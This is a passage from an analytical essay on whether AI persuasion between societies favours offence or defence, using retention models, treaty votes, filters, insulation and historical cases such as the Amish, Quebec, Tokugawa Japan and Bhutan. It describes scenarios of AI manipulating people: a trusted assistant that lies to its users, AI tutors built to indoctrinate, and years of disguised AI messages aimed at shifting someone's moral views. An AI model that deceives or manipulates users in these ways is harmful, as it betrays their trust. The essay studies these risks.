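The lasting shift is very sensitive to r:

| Monthly retention (r) | Left after ten months | Lasting shift from 1 point a month |
| --- | --- | --- |
| 0.40 | almost nothing | 1.7 |
| 0.83 | 16% | 5.9 |
| 0.95 | 60% | 20 |
| 0.99 | 90% | 100, the whole scale |

Opinions about a policy may have a low r and deeper attitudes a high one. In *General Intellectual Humility Is Malleable Through AI-Mediated Reflective Dialogue* (2026), talking with an AI made people more willing to admit they might be wrong, and the gain was just as large two weeks later. In the moral-dilemma experiment by Lyu and colleagues, belief in judging actions by their consequences also showed no clear decline after two weeks, but belief in fixed rules clearly declined.

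Two weeks is too short to show much about whether a shift lasts, though. With an r of 0.83, only 9% of a shift would disappear in that time. The humility experiment had 400 participants, and its margin of error is wide enough to include a loss of about half the shift.

### How a temporary shift becomes permanent

Suppose 46% of R's voters favor a permanent treaty with E, and each one-point change in opinion changes the vote by one point. E needs to gain just over 4 points, and only for the day of the vote, so it can run its whole campaign in the last month. The treaty passes with 50.1%. A year later support has fallen back below 47%, but the treaty stays in force until E agrees to release R.

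This reverses the cost comparison. R could undo an ordinary shift of opinion at no cost by waiting, but waiting won't undo a treaty.

Voting rules can restore much of the advantage of waiting. If R requires a second vote a year later, E has to pay for nearly 4 more points, almost doubling its spending. If R instead requires 55% in a single vote, E needs more than 9 points. R doesn't have to out-argue anyone under either rule, but both rules delay changes that its citizens might want for good reasons. An exit clause has less of this drawback. If a simple majority can leave at any time, E has to keep that majority from forming for as long as it wants the treaty to last.

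A new school curriculum works differently because it changes the forces acting on opinion. R's taxpayers pay teachers to repeat the message every school day, so the persuasion continues at no cost to E. The children who grow up with it become the families and journalists who set the level that opinions drift back to.

*Risks from AI persuasion*, by Beth Barnes, describes a pessimistic scenario in which authoritarian schools use AI tutors designed to instill an ideology, and long-term studies show which tactics work best. Barnes thought it more likely that the tutors would be only a little better at indoctrination than a state's existing teachers and textbooks. If she is right, E's success depends mostly on getting its curriculum adopted and very little on how good its AI tutors are.

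### Strangers and assistants

Barnes also gave an evolutionary reason to expect people to be hard to manipulate. Our ancestors gained by manipulating others and lost by falling for manipulation, so natural selection should have left few easy tricks that work on us. She pointed out that MKUltra, the CIA's secret research into mind control, achieved little, and that only about 5% of Americans switched between leaning Republican and leaning Democratic from 2011 to 2017.

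Barnes doubted only that people would change their actions in important ways after brief contact with someone they have no reason to trust. Experiments in which an unknown partner shifts opinions by 13 points in 15 minutes don't refute that. Agreeing a little more with a policy proposal does the listener no harm, so people have little evolutionary reason to resist it. Her argument does suggest that a stranger's chatbot is less likely to get people to abandon their religion or their country.

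The argument doesn't cover persuaders whom people trust. Barnes imagined an assistant that is reliable on everything its user can check, such as train times and recipes. The user comes to trust it on things they can't check, and lets it summarize the news. In 2021 she made two estimates, which she called "very made-up". She gave a 30% chance that such an assistant would become possible at least a year before AI that could plan over long periods, and a 15% chance to a more extreme AI that could win the trust of half the people who talked to it, even after they had been warned it might be lying.

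A trusted assistant would also solve E's problem of reach. Hackenburg and colleagues point out that platforms check who is using them, that people have limited attention, and that hardly anyone outside a paid survey would sit through 14 minutes of argument. They add that in mass persuasion, the number of people who see a message usually matters more than how persuasive it is. These obstacles protect R from a campaign by strangers. But hundreds of millions of people already talk to chatbots every week, sometimes about politics. If a company in E supplies the chatbot that R's citizens use for homework and tax forms, it already has the 180,000 hours of attention.

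Equal access to the best AI wouldn't remove this advantage. Hackenburg and colleagues note that even when both sides use the same models, the companies that build them can still decide which positions the models will argue for. R might pay for a chatbot to defend its day of rest and find that it argues the case weakly or not at all. But cheap persuasion could also help small charities and local activists compete with richer rivals. It could help a small country in the same way, if that country can run a model that nobody abroad can alter. The 2025 experiments showed that such a model needn't be among the largest.

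### Answering in kind

According to the strategy-stealing argument, R can keep its place by persuading as E does. Christiano listed persuasion among the ways the argument could fail, and credited Dai with emphasizing the problem. Some values may be easier to argue for than others. In Christiano's example, a simple ideology such as maximizing the complexity of the universe might win converts more easily than the complicated and partly unspoken values most people hold. People with the simple ideology could then gain more influence through persuasion than everyone else who copies them.

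Suppose E's chatbots move listeners 13 points toward E's ideology, while R's equally capable chatbots move them back only 9. R can still hold its position, but it needs 13 conversations for every 9 of E's, or about 44% more. Nobody knows how much real value systems differ in how easily chatbots can move people toward them.

R may not be willing to copy E at all. How much persuasive effect it gives up depends on what it refuses to do. Suppose it only refuses to use false claims. In the 2026 experiments, going from about 12 checkable claims per conversation to about 37 was associated with a gain of 4.2 points. If each equal percentage increase in claims adds the same number of points, an AI that dropped 30% of its claims for being inaccurate would lose about 1.3 points out of nearly 14. That estimate is rough, but it suggests that R would lose little by refusing to use false claims, and even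 less if its AI could replace them with true ones.

Refusing to persuade anyone, even at home, does R far more harm, because E's persuasion then goes unanswered. R's government could stay silent and let parties, churches and newspapers respond, but they may not have AI as good as E's. As a middle course, R could try to persuade its own citizens but never try to change minds in E. R can then prevent losses but can't make gains, so any losses are permanent and E risks nothing by trying again.

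Dai also pointed out that people who are certain of their values can tell their AI to block any message that might change those values, but people who suspect they may be mistaken can't do this without giving up the chance to find out. If E is sure of its values and R is still questioning its own, persuasion flows mostly from E to R, even if both have the same AI and neither lies.

### Machines that read messages first

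R could also use AI to screen the messages it receives. Christiano has imagined a future in which automated systems read most messages before he does and tell him what effect the sender seems to intend. In a discussion with Dai, he argued that recognizing manipulation takes about as much skill as producing it. An attacker might draft a thousand messages and send the one most likely to mislead. Choosing that message requires predicting how the reader will react, and a defender with equally good AI can make the same prediction when the message arrives.

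Dai objected that an attack could look like friendship. Someone could tell an AI to write to Christiano in their name, over years if necessary, until he adopted a particular moral theory and began spreading it. Every message would read like ordinary talk about philosophy. Christiano thought the defender would eventually notice that the errors kept going in the same direction. He conceded that this is harder when the right answer depends on things other people know and the defender doesn't.

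Dai also worried about how the filters would affect honest people. If R's filters treat an unexpected change of mind as a sign of AI manipulation, a woman who has changed her mind for good reasons learns that her friends' filters may block her if she tells them. Eventually people say only what the filters will let through, and the society's moral thinking can go no further than what the filters' builders imagined.

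Christiano proposed postponing such questions. People could tell their AI not to treat messages from untrusted sources as evidence about what is good, and return to moral philosophy together once the period of rapid technological change was over. He was less sure that people would stop arguing on the internet in the meantime. Dai is more pessimistic in *Wei Dai's Shortform*. He thinks defending against AI persuasion may require solving metaphilosophy, or working out what makes philosophical reasoning correct. He lists this among several problems and thinks at least one of them will likely remain unsolved without a long pause in AI development, perhaps of several decades.

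Filters should work better on factual claims, but they have to run continuously there too. In *Dialogues with AI Reduce Beliefs in Misinformation* (2025), people judged over four weeks whether various claims were true. They did much better while an AI was helping them. Their unassisted accuracy on new claims fell during the study, and it fell faster just after a session with the AI than between sessions, perhaps because they were tired or had begun to rely on it. So R has to keep paying for its filters just as E has to keep paying for its campaign, and R's citizens may become easier to fool if the filters ever fail.

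Barnes thought the outcome would depend on whether people adopted truthful assistants before persuasion became very powerful, because the assistants could then protect them. If persuasive systems spread first, whoever controlled them could take over any later attempt to certify which AI is truthful.

### Ideologies that spread themselves

In the cases so far, E has wanted to change R and has funded the effort. In *Risks from AI persuasion*, Barnes describes a process that needs no such plan. She drew heavily on the ideas of Carl Shulman, who also researches the long-run effects of AI, but cautioned that her essay might not represent his views.

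Ideologies already compete for followers, and those that require followers to convert others and raise their children strictly tend to grow. Their growth is limited because children often reject their parents' beliefs, luck plays a part, and ideas that fit the facts have some advantage. Barnes expects persuasive AI to weaken all three limits. Followers would stay and converts would learn the doctrine more exactly, so an ideology's success would depend less on whether it is right and more on how strongly its followers are urged to spread it.

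Suppose half of a population follows R's way of life and half follows E's, and in every generation E's followers convert 2% of R's while R's convert nobody. After ten generations, 41% of the population still follows R's way of life. If AI raises the conversion rate to 10%, only 17% does. Better persuasion makes R lose far more followers through its reluctance to recruit, even if nobody in E thinks of R as a target.

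The example assumes that converts stay converted, but the experiments give little reason to expect this after one or two conversations. It also ignores parents, who in Bisin and Verdier's model work harder to pass on their culture as it becomes rarer. Barnes expected parents to fear that other people's AI would manipulate their children, and so to allow them only content that matches the family's beliefs. In the extreme case, society would divide into groups that never hear one another, or a single authoritarian ideology would become permanent. Persuasion between such groups would strongly favor the defense. R might survive this way, but it could no longer learn that it was wrong.

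In a 2020 essay on persuasion tools, the AI forecaster Daniel Kokotajlo reached a similar conclusion from more modest assumptions. He expected the tools to improve gradually and defenses to improve too. His examples included better-targeted advertising and news feeds, chatbots, and "coaches" that would tell a person what to say next to win someone over. He thought AI had an advantage over older propaganda because it could learn from millions of conversations at once, while a propagandist had to guess from slow and noisy signs whether a slogan was working.

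Kokotajlo granted that if every ideology got equally good tools, the balance between them might not change. But he expected that large ideologies would have more money and data and that the tools would improve with use, so the world would have fewer, stronger ideologies and fewer splinter groups. He gave about a 5% chance that this problem was more important than aligning AI with human goals. A reader of Barnes's essay described a similar danger that doesn't require advanced chatbots. If censorship became a hundred times cheaper and propaganda twice as effective, the ideologies with access to the new methods would spread at the expense of the rest.

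The influence operations that AI companies have exposed so far haven't produced anything like this consolidation. Still, Kokotajlo's point about size gives R good reason to worry about being outgrown, since a neighbor with ten times as many users has ten times as many conversations to learn from.

### Whether truth has an advantage

If true beliefs were easier to defend than false ones, R could persuade honestly and expect to win whenever it was right. The psychiatrist and essayist Scott Alexander argued for something like this in "Guided by the Beauty of Our Weapons" (2017). Violence and clever rhetoric, he wrote, work equally well whether the people using them are right or wrong, so they favor whoever has more of them. Reasoned debate favors the side that is right, because that side has better evidence. A movement that gives up on debate can therefore win only if it happens to be stronger.

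He meant a debate in which two people talk directly, both have chosen to be there, and each accepts that the other might be right. They have time to look things up and no audience to impress. He thought this kind of debate changes minds slowly, one person at a time.

The 2026 findings seem at first to count against Alexander's view. Accurate and inaccurate claims were about equally linked to persuasion, and listeners could hardly tell when a persuader was making things up. Researchers have also used chatbots to talk people both out of conspiracy theories and into them. A stream of factual claims thus seems to work for either side, much as Alexander thought rhetoric did.

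But those conversations didn't meet his conditions. The AI was instructed to win and couldn't change its mind, while the listener had little time to check its claims and heard no one argue the other side. Well-informed listeners were not much better protected. AI's lead over human persuaders was 5.4 points among them and 7.0 among listeners who knew less about the issue. The experiments show that citing many facts doesn't make a conversation favor the truth. They don't test whether someone with time to check claims would reach the right answer more often than the wrong one after hearing two honest AI systems argue opposite sides.

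Truth could also help after the conversation, because people may later encounter facts that contradict a false belief. Suppose R's true claims have a monthly retention of 0.9 and E's false ones 0.7. If each side pushed opinion by 1 point a month, R would eventually sustain a shift of 10 points and E about 3, even if listeners could not tell true claims from false ones when they heard them. A little evidence supports this, since people whom a chatbot had talked out of a conspiracy theory still believed it less two months later. But the ten-month survey did not report separate results for accurate and inaccurate claims.

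This kind of advantage helps most where people can see mistakes. Kokotajlo thought that science, stock markets and sports betting reward people for being right, but that religion and politics don't seem to. A reader replied that printing and radio were also controlled by a few people at first, and became more truthful as more people took part. Kokotajlo doubted that this would happen again, because nearly everyone was already on social media. R can show its citizens what the rents are in E, but there is no similar way to settle whether a day of rest is worth keeping.

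In the 2026 study, some models were more accurate than the human persuaders and others were far less accurate. Hackenburg and colleagues conclude that if audiences can't screen out false claims, accuracy will depend on the people who build and deploy the models.

### When each side is right

The argument for defense is right when R's citizens encounter E's AI only occasionally, without forming a relationship with it, and someone in R responds to its arguments. Even a campaign that reaches one adult in 13 every month then keeps opinion only a few points from where it would otherwise be, and nearly all of that effect disappears within a year after the campaign stops. R's side needs AI of roughly the same quality, but it can stay honest without losing much, and its defense doesn't depend on truth having any special advantage.

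AI persuasion favors offense if E can aim at a single decision that binds R afterwards, if R refuses to respond to E's persuasion, or if E's companies run the assistants that R's citizens consult every day. R can protect itself against a single bad vote with an exit clause or a second ballot, and it can decide to respond. Replacing a foreign assistant that people trust is much harder, because they may ask that assistant whether to replace it.

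Which argument is right about deep values depends on how much of a push lasts, which nobody has measured. If loyalties and moral convictions recover from a push as fast as policy opinions do, R can safely be patient. If a tenth of every push's effect is permanent, a patient E will succeed within a few decades unless R pushes back.

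## Insulation and what it costs

R could also keep out E's chatbots and anything else from E that might change R. Insulation means deliberately limiting a society's contact with outside goods, media, money or people. A country can limit one of these without limiting the others, and each limit protects against different losses.

| What R limits | What this blocks | What it leaves open |
| --- | --- | --- |
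| Goods, by tariffs or import bans | Dependence on E's market, and tastes that follow E's products | Land sales, broadcasts, emigration |
| Media, by jamming or banning channels and chatbots | Most persuasion, and absorption through films and serials | Land sales, emigration, what relatives abroad write home |
| Money, by barring foreign owners or lenders | Purchase | Absorption and persuasion |
| People coming in, by visas and limits on settlement | Being outnumbered at home, and many mixed marriages | Purchase from abroad, media, emigration |
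| People going out, by exit permits | Loss of members to E | Purchase and media |

No kind of insulation protects R from being outgrown, and closing the border usually slows R's growth more than E's.

### The Amish

The Amish are a Christian group, mostly descended from Swiss and German settlers, who limit their use of outside goods and media while living among some 340 million other Americans. Elizabethtown College's *Amish Population Profile 2026* puts their number in North America at 421,200, up 32% since 2017. Holmes's *Amish Population Surpasses 400,000* gives 5,000 for 1900, so their number has doubled about every 20 years for more than a century. At that pace, they would number about 13 million in another century.

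Hardly any outsiders join the Amish. The Amish population grows because families have five or more children on average, and at least 85% of those children join the church as young adults. With five children per couple, a community keeps its size if about 40% of them stay, so far more could leave without the Amish shrinking in number.

Each congregation of 20 to 40 households sets its own rules on technology. Most forbid members to own a car but let them ride in someone else's. They don't let members connect their homes to the public electricity grid, though many allow batteries, solar panels or tools that run on compressed air. A family may have a telephone in a shed at the end of the lane. Hardly any congregation allows television. Members consider how a device would affect family and community life. A car, for example, would make it easy to live far from one's neighbors.

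Stricter groups seem to keep more of their children. In *An Amish Paradox* (2010), Charles Hurst and David McConnell reported that around Holmes County, Ohio, one of the strict groups kept well over 90%, while the more relaxed New Order Amish kept about 60%. But strict groups are also harder to leave. Amish schooling usually ends at about age 14, and relatives may refuse to eat with adults who leave after baptism. High retention therefore doesn't prove that everyone who stays is content.

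The Amish don't serve in the military, but the United States defends them and its courts protect their property. They sell furniture and vegetables to their neighbors, go to ordinary hospitals and hire outsiders to drive them. They can refuse a technology without becoming easier to invade, because the country around them hasn't refused it. If R insulated itself in the same way, it would have to find someone else to defend it.

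### Quebec

French speakers are a large majority in Quebec but only about 2% of the people of North America. The province's 1977 Charter of the French Language set rules for schools and businesses, which Charles Taylor defended. Its largest effect was on the schooling of immigrants' children. Most of them went to English-language schools before the charter, but by the 2010s about nine in ten went to French ones.

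Outside Quebec, the share of Canadians who speak mainly French at home fell by about half between 1971 and 2021, from 4.3% to roughly 2%. In Quebec it fell from about 81% to 77.5%. The comparison overstates the charter's effect, since a majority keeps its language more easily than scattered minorities do. Statistics Canada, quoted by MTL Blog, says Quebec's share has been falling since 2001, though the number of people who speak mainly French at home has risen. In a 2024 survey of 45,280 people by the Institut de la statistique du Québec, the province's statistics office, 56% spoke only French with family and friends, 4% spoke only English, and 30% spoke both, sometimes with another language as well.

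The charter helped drive businesses and English speakers out of Quebec. In January 1978 the insurer Sun Life announced that it would move its head office from Montreal to Toronto, and it blamed the language law. Between 1976 and 1981 about 100,000 more English speakers left Quebec for other provinces than arrived from them. Some left because a party that wanted independence had come to power in 1976, and businesses had already been moving to Toronto for decades.

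The charter also did not keep out American films, music or, later, websites. In 2024 the province's commissioner for the French language, Benoît Dubreuil, warned that young people were turning to English for both work and culture, according to QCNA (2024), an association of local newspapers. A 2022 reform, Bill 96, had already extended the French requirements to smaller businesses, capped enrollment at English-language colleges and required government offices to use French with nearly everyone. The government itself has been slow to comply. In May 2026 the province's language office found that the websites of seven major agencies generally still let users switch freely to English, Global News reported.

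The office also received a record 11,125 complaints about language in the year to March 2026, according to CBC News' *French language complaints in Quebec hit record high, OQLF says* (2026). The increase may reflect more English in shops, or more people who know where to complain.

### Japan under the Tokugawa shoguns

The Tokugawa shoguns, who ruled Japan from 1603 to 1868, insulated a whole country. They feared that Japan's Christians, perhaps 300,000 people by the early seventeenth century, would side with Spain or Portugal. In 1635 they forbade Japanese people to go abroad and made returning punishable by death. They expelled the Portuguese in 1639, after a revolt by mostly Christian peasants. From 1641 the only Europeans they admitted were a dozen or so Dutch traders, whom they confined to Dejima, a small artificial island in Nagasaki harbor.

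Chinese merchants also traded at Nagasaki, and two of Japan's regional lords handled trade with Korea and the Ryukyu Islands. The historian Ronald Toby therefore argues that the shoguns were managing foreign contact and never meant to end it.

For two centuries the policy did what they wanted. Japan was at peace, no foreign power attacked it in earnest, and Christianity all but disappeared from view. (When a French priest opened a church in Nagasaki in 1865, villagers came to tell him that their families had kept the faith in secret.)

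Some European knowledge reached Japan through Nagasaki, especially after 1720, when the shogun relaxed a ban on foreign books. In 1771 the physician Sugita Genpaku took a Dutch anatomy book to the dissection of an executed criminal and saw that its drawings were right and his Chinese textbooks were wrong. He and his friends published a translation three years later. Much still arrived late. Edward Jenner published his work on the smallpox vaccine in England in 1798, and the vaccine reached China in 1805, but doctors in Japan had no working supply until 1849.

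News of the outside world reached Japan faster than technical skills did. The shogun's officials could read about steamships, but Japan had no foundries or engineers to build them. They also knew that Britain had beaten China in the Opium War of 1839 to 1842, because the Dutch gave them a yearly report on world events. In 1844 the Dutch king wrote to warn the shogun that the same could happen to Japan, and advised him to open the country. The shogun's government politely declined.

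In July 1853 the American commodore Matthew Perry anchored near Edo, now Tokyo, with four warships and demanded a treaty. The shogun's coastal guns could do little against them, and the city depended on rice shipped by sea. Perry returned with a larger fleet and got his treaty in March 1854. Under further treaties from 1858, Japan lost control of its tariffs, and foreigners there answered only to their own consuls' courts. Japan didn't regain full control of its tariffs until 1911. The shogunate fell in 1868, partly because its concessions had made it look weak.

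Insulation had protected Japan from persuasion and absorption, but after two centuries Japan could no longer defend its own harbors. Closure wasn't the only possible cause of such weakness, since Britain conquered much of India, which had traded with Europeans for centuries. Japan also recovered quickly, defeating Russia in 1905, little more than 50 years after Perry's arrival.

### The price of falling behind

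A country that closes itself off loses the ordinary gains from trade and learns more slowly. The economists Daniel Bernhofen and John Brown estimated in 2005 that free trade would have raised Japan's income in the early 1850s by at most 8% or 9%. A one-time loss of that size would cut R's share of its joint output with E from 50% to about 48%.

The greater harm of insulation is that it slows learning. The economic historian Angus Maddison estimated that output per person rose by about 29% in Japan and 75% in Britain between 1600 and 1820. Britain also had coal and an empire, so Japan's closure can't explain the whole difference.

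In 1966 Richard Nelson and Edmund Phelps proposed a simple model of how a country learns from a more advanced one. Let A be the level of technology in E and B the level in R. Suppose R invents nothing, and each year closes a fraction φ of the gap by copying:

dB/dt = φ(A − B)

If E's technology grows at a rate g, R's eventually grows at the same rate but stays behind. R's growth rate is φ(A/B − 1), and setting it equal to g gives

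B/A = φ / (φ + g)

Closing the country lowers φ. The table gives R's technology as a percentage of E's once the ratio has settled.

| Fraction of the gap closed each year (φ) | E's technology grows 2% a year | E's technology grows 10% a year |
| --- | --- | --- |
| 8%, an open country | 80% | 44% |
| 2%, limited contact | 50% | 17% |
| 0.5%, one guarded port | 20% | 5% |

With limited contact, R doesn't keep falling further behind. At 2% growth it ends up with half of E's technology, about 35 years behind. But if E speeds up, R must copy faster to keep the same share. If R needs at least half of E's technology to defend its border, its copying rate φ must be at least E's growth rate g. A guarded port may let in enough technology while foreign technology changes slowly but far too little once it changes fast, which fits what happened to Japan in the age of steam.

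Some kinds of insulation reduce φ much more than others. The Åland Islands give up very little knowledge by refusing to sell land to outsiders, while a country that bars foreign factories or forbids its students to go abroad gives up a great deal. R should therefore start with limits on land sales, and think harder before it limits machines, books or study.

Advanced AI would make the choice harder, because the same product could both persuade and teach. In Tom Davidson's account of growth after AGI, Germany keeps up because American AI tells German workers how to build better robots. If R blocked E's AI systems because they might change its citizens' values, it would also lose that technical help. R could avoid that loss by running a capable model of its own, or by allowing E's systems in its factories but not its schools.

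### Bhutan

Bhutan, a Buddhist kingdom of about 765,000 people between India and China, has tried to adopt outside technology without losing its culture. It began building roads and schools in the 1960s but did not allow television until June 1999. Kinley Dorji, a newspaper editor there, told the BBC that Bhutan would never be a military or economic power, so its strength had to be its unique society. He called television an "aerial invasion".

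The country soon had 45 channels. The government banned MTV, Fashion TV and a channel that showed American wrestling, which had become a craze in schools. Denyer's *Bhutan wonders if TV really brings happiness* reported in 2007 that the wrestling had moved to other channels, while football fans had lost the Champions League. In a 2003 survey by the information ministry, more than 66% of respondents said television had been good for society, and 7.3% disagreed. Bhutan's broadcaster had started a popular soap opera, and local films filled the capital's cinemas.

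Bhutan limits tourism by price. The *Tourism Levy Act of Bhutan 2022* (2022) set a fee of $200 a night. The government halved it in 2023, and the lower rate runs until August 2027, according to BBS's *Tourism industry calls for clarity as USD 100 SDF sunset period nears* (2026). Indians pay only 1,200 ngultrum (less than $15), and they made up 62% of the nearly 210,000 visitors in 2025, according to BBS's *Bhutan tourism rebounds, tourist arrivals up 44% in 2025* (2026). So the fee mostly keeps out visitors from far away and hardly affects those from India, the giant neighbor that buys Bhutan's electricity and helps defend it.

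Bhutan's recent losses have come from its own people leaving. About 9% of the population had emigrated by 2025, and youth unemployment stood at 20.6%, according to the World Bank (2026). Alaref, Etang Ndip and colleagues (2025) report in *Migration Dynamics in Bhutan* that the number of Bhutanese in Australia doubled from 12,424 in 2020 to 25,363 in 2024. In their survey, 49% of the migrants had worked for the government and 53% had a university degree, compared with 7% of working-age people in Bhutan who had a degree.

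Most of these migrants had earned less than 40,000 ngultrum a month at home, and most of those with jobs in Australia earned at least 60,000. But many lost status, since 46% had held professional jobs in Bhutan and only 3% did in Australia, where many clean buildings or care for the elderly. One in five said they would need more than 100,000 a month to come back, which only the top 1% of earners in Bhutan make.

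Emigration from Bhutan to Australia has fallen. The newspaper The Bhutanese reports, in *10,167 Bhutanese get visas to Australia in last 12 months*, that 13,932 students and family members left for Australia in the year to June 2023 and 4,356 in the year to June 2026. But in the later year 5,811 Bhutanese already in Australia got new visas, so many are staying on.

Television may have made Australia more attractive, though nobody has measured that. The migrants in the survey went mainly for education and higher pay, and 38% gave inadequate earnings as their main reason for leaving. Bhutan had also taught its children in English since the 1960s, which connected the country to the world and later made it easy for them to leave. Bhutan could stop the emigration by closing its airport, but that would mean keeping people in against their will.

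### Who may insulate whom

The Canadian philosopher Will Kymlicka drew the most widely used distinction on this question in *Multicultural Citizenship* (1995), between the external protections and the internal restrictions that a group may seek. External protections shield the group from the larger society's decisions, such as buying up its land or outvoting it on the language of its schools. Internal restrictions limit what its own members can do, so that dissent doesn't change the group. Kymlicka thinks liberals should support some external protections, because they put a small group on a more equal footing with a large one, but should reject internal restrictions that keep members from questioning and revising the group's traditions.

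By this standard R may ban E's government from buying R's farms, but may not punish a citizen for joining E's church. East Germany's youth squads enforced an internal restriction when they tore down antennas. Bhutan's government also enforced internal restrictions around 1990, when it imposed the northern majority's dress on everyone, dropped Nepali from the schools and drove out roughly 100,000 Nepali-speaking people, whom it described as illegal immigrants.

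Many laws protect a group from outsiders and restrict its own members at the same time. A law against selling land to foreigners also limits the farmer who wants to sell. Kymlicka noted that limits on selling land in indigenous reserves also make it hard to borrow. He treated this as a by-product of a justified protection, which seems right where members can vote to change the rule. Quebec's school law is harder to classify, because it protects French from English by limiting the choices of French-speaking parents.

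In *Wisconsin v. Yoder* (1972), the US Supreme Court let Amish parents take their children out of school after eighth grade. Justice William Douglas objected that the court had considered only the parents' wishes, when the children might want to be pianists or astronauts. Kymlicka also saw the exemption as an internal restriction, since it limits what children learn about the outside world. The philosopher Chandran Kukathas, in *The Liberal Archipelago* (2003), would let groups run their own affairs, even illiberally, as long as members are free to leave. Susan Moller Okin argued against this kind of view that leaving is least realistic for those who most need to, such as girls who have little schooling and marry early.

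### Alexander's Archipelago

In *Archipelago and Atomic Communitarianism* (2014), Scott Alexander imagined a system built on the right to leave. A wizard reveals a chain of empty islands, and any group of like-minded people may settle one under its own rules. A common government, UniGov, runs the only army and stops the islands from attacking or polluting one another.

UniGov also prevents what Alexander calls "memetic contamination". If an island wants no media that treat women as objects, no other island may broadcast them there, and nobody may bring televisions to people who want to live without modern technology. Each community decides how much contact it has with the rest. R wouldn't need filters or jammers, because UniGov would stop E from sending. But a resident who wanted E's films would have to move to see them.

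Alexander gives children more protection than he gives adults. Anyone who wants to leave gets a free ticket from a UniGov embassy, and UniGov destroys any city that tries to hold people back. He doesn't think this is enough for children, who may not know that leaving is possible or may feel too guilty to try. So UniGov enforces strict laws on child-rearing, and every child must take a class, taught by a UniGov teacher, that describes the other islands and explains how to leave. No island can opt out, so an Amish island would have to accept more outside culture than Wisconsin now requires.

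He also foresaw a problem like Bhutan's, in which families might use an island's expensive schools and then move somewhere with lower taxes. He tentatively suggests taxing such people more in their new homes, perhaps with the money going to UniGov so that nobody has to pay a community that oppressed them.

Critics have asked who would staff UniGov, who would write its lessons and what would stop it from abusing the only army. Alexander says little about this beyond hoping that the islanders would be proud of UniGov. Another objection is that an island can't enforce its rules if anyone can escape punishment by sailing away, and that it may break up into ever smaller communities. Alexander doubted that the plan was practical, because there is no empty land and Americans seldom move for political reasons, even though they can move freely among 50 states with different laws. He saw the plan as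 an ideal case for comparison, and suggested that people move toward it by letting subcultures keep to themselves.

His plan also wouldn't prevent a society from being outgrown or bought out. UniGov would stop broadcasts and invasions, but a rich island could still outgrow a poor one, buy its harbor and hire its young people.

### Holding the whole world still

A common authority could go further than UniGov and stop change everywhere. Some philosophers have proposed a "long reflection", in which humanity, once safe from extinction, would put off irreversible projects such as settling space until it had worked out what is valuable. This would extend R's restraint for the sake of thinking to everyone. Hanson (2021) notes in *‘Long reflection’ is crazy bad idea* that proposed lengths run from centuries to millions of years.

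The economist Robin Hanson objects that most irreversible change has no single cause that anyone could forbid. Millions of people make small choices that push in the same direction, and within a few decades the combined result may be too hard to undo. Preventing that for centuries would take far more control than preventing nuclear war, and he thinks any body with that much control should be called a world government. He also doubts that the reflection would ever end. People would get used to a world that did nothing but discuss values, and if ending the reflection required broad agreement, a small group could block it forever.

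Felix Stocker notes in *Reflecting on the Long Reflection* that making humanity safe enough to start reflecting might itself require a global government, and creating one is the kind of momentous choice that the reflection is supposed to come before.

Defenders answer that a reflection could allow changes that are expensive to reverse and forbid only those that nobody could ever reverse, such as extinction. Hanson replies that if cost is no object, almost nothing except extinction is irreversible, so this rule would forbid very little. A better answer for the defenders is to propose pausing only one dangerous technology for some decades, which would require inspectors and treaties but not supervision of how people live.

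In a later post, *Beware Competent World Govt*, Hanson worries most about a world government that works well. If its goal were to stay in power while pleasing its residents, it might be very good at preventing rivals from arising and people from settling space, while its population lived comfortably but shrank to nothing.

R can keep itself from changing without a world government, as the Amish do in groups of a few dozen households. But unless E also agrees to wait, E will grow while R deliberates, settle whatever is unclaimed and hire many of the people R was relying on to do the deliberating.
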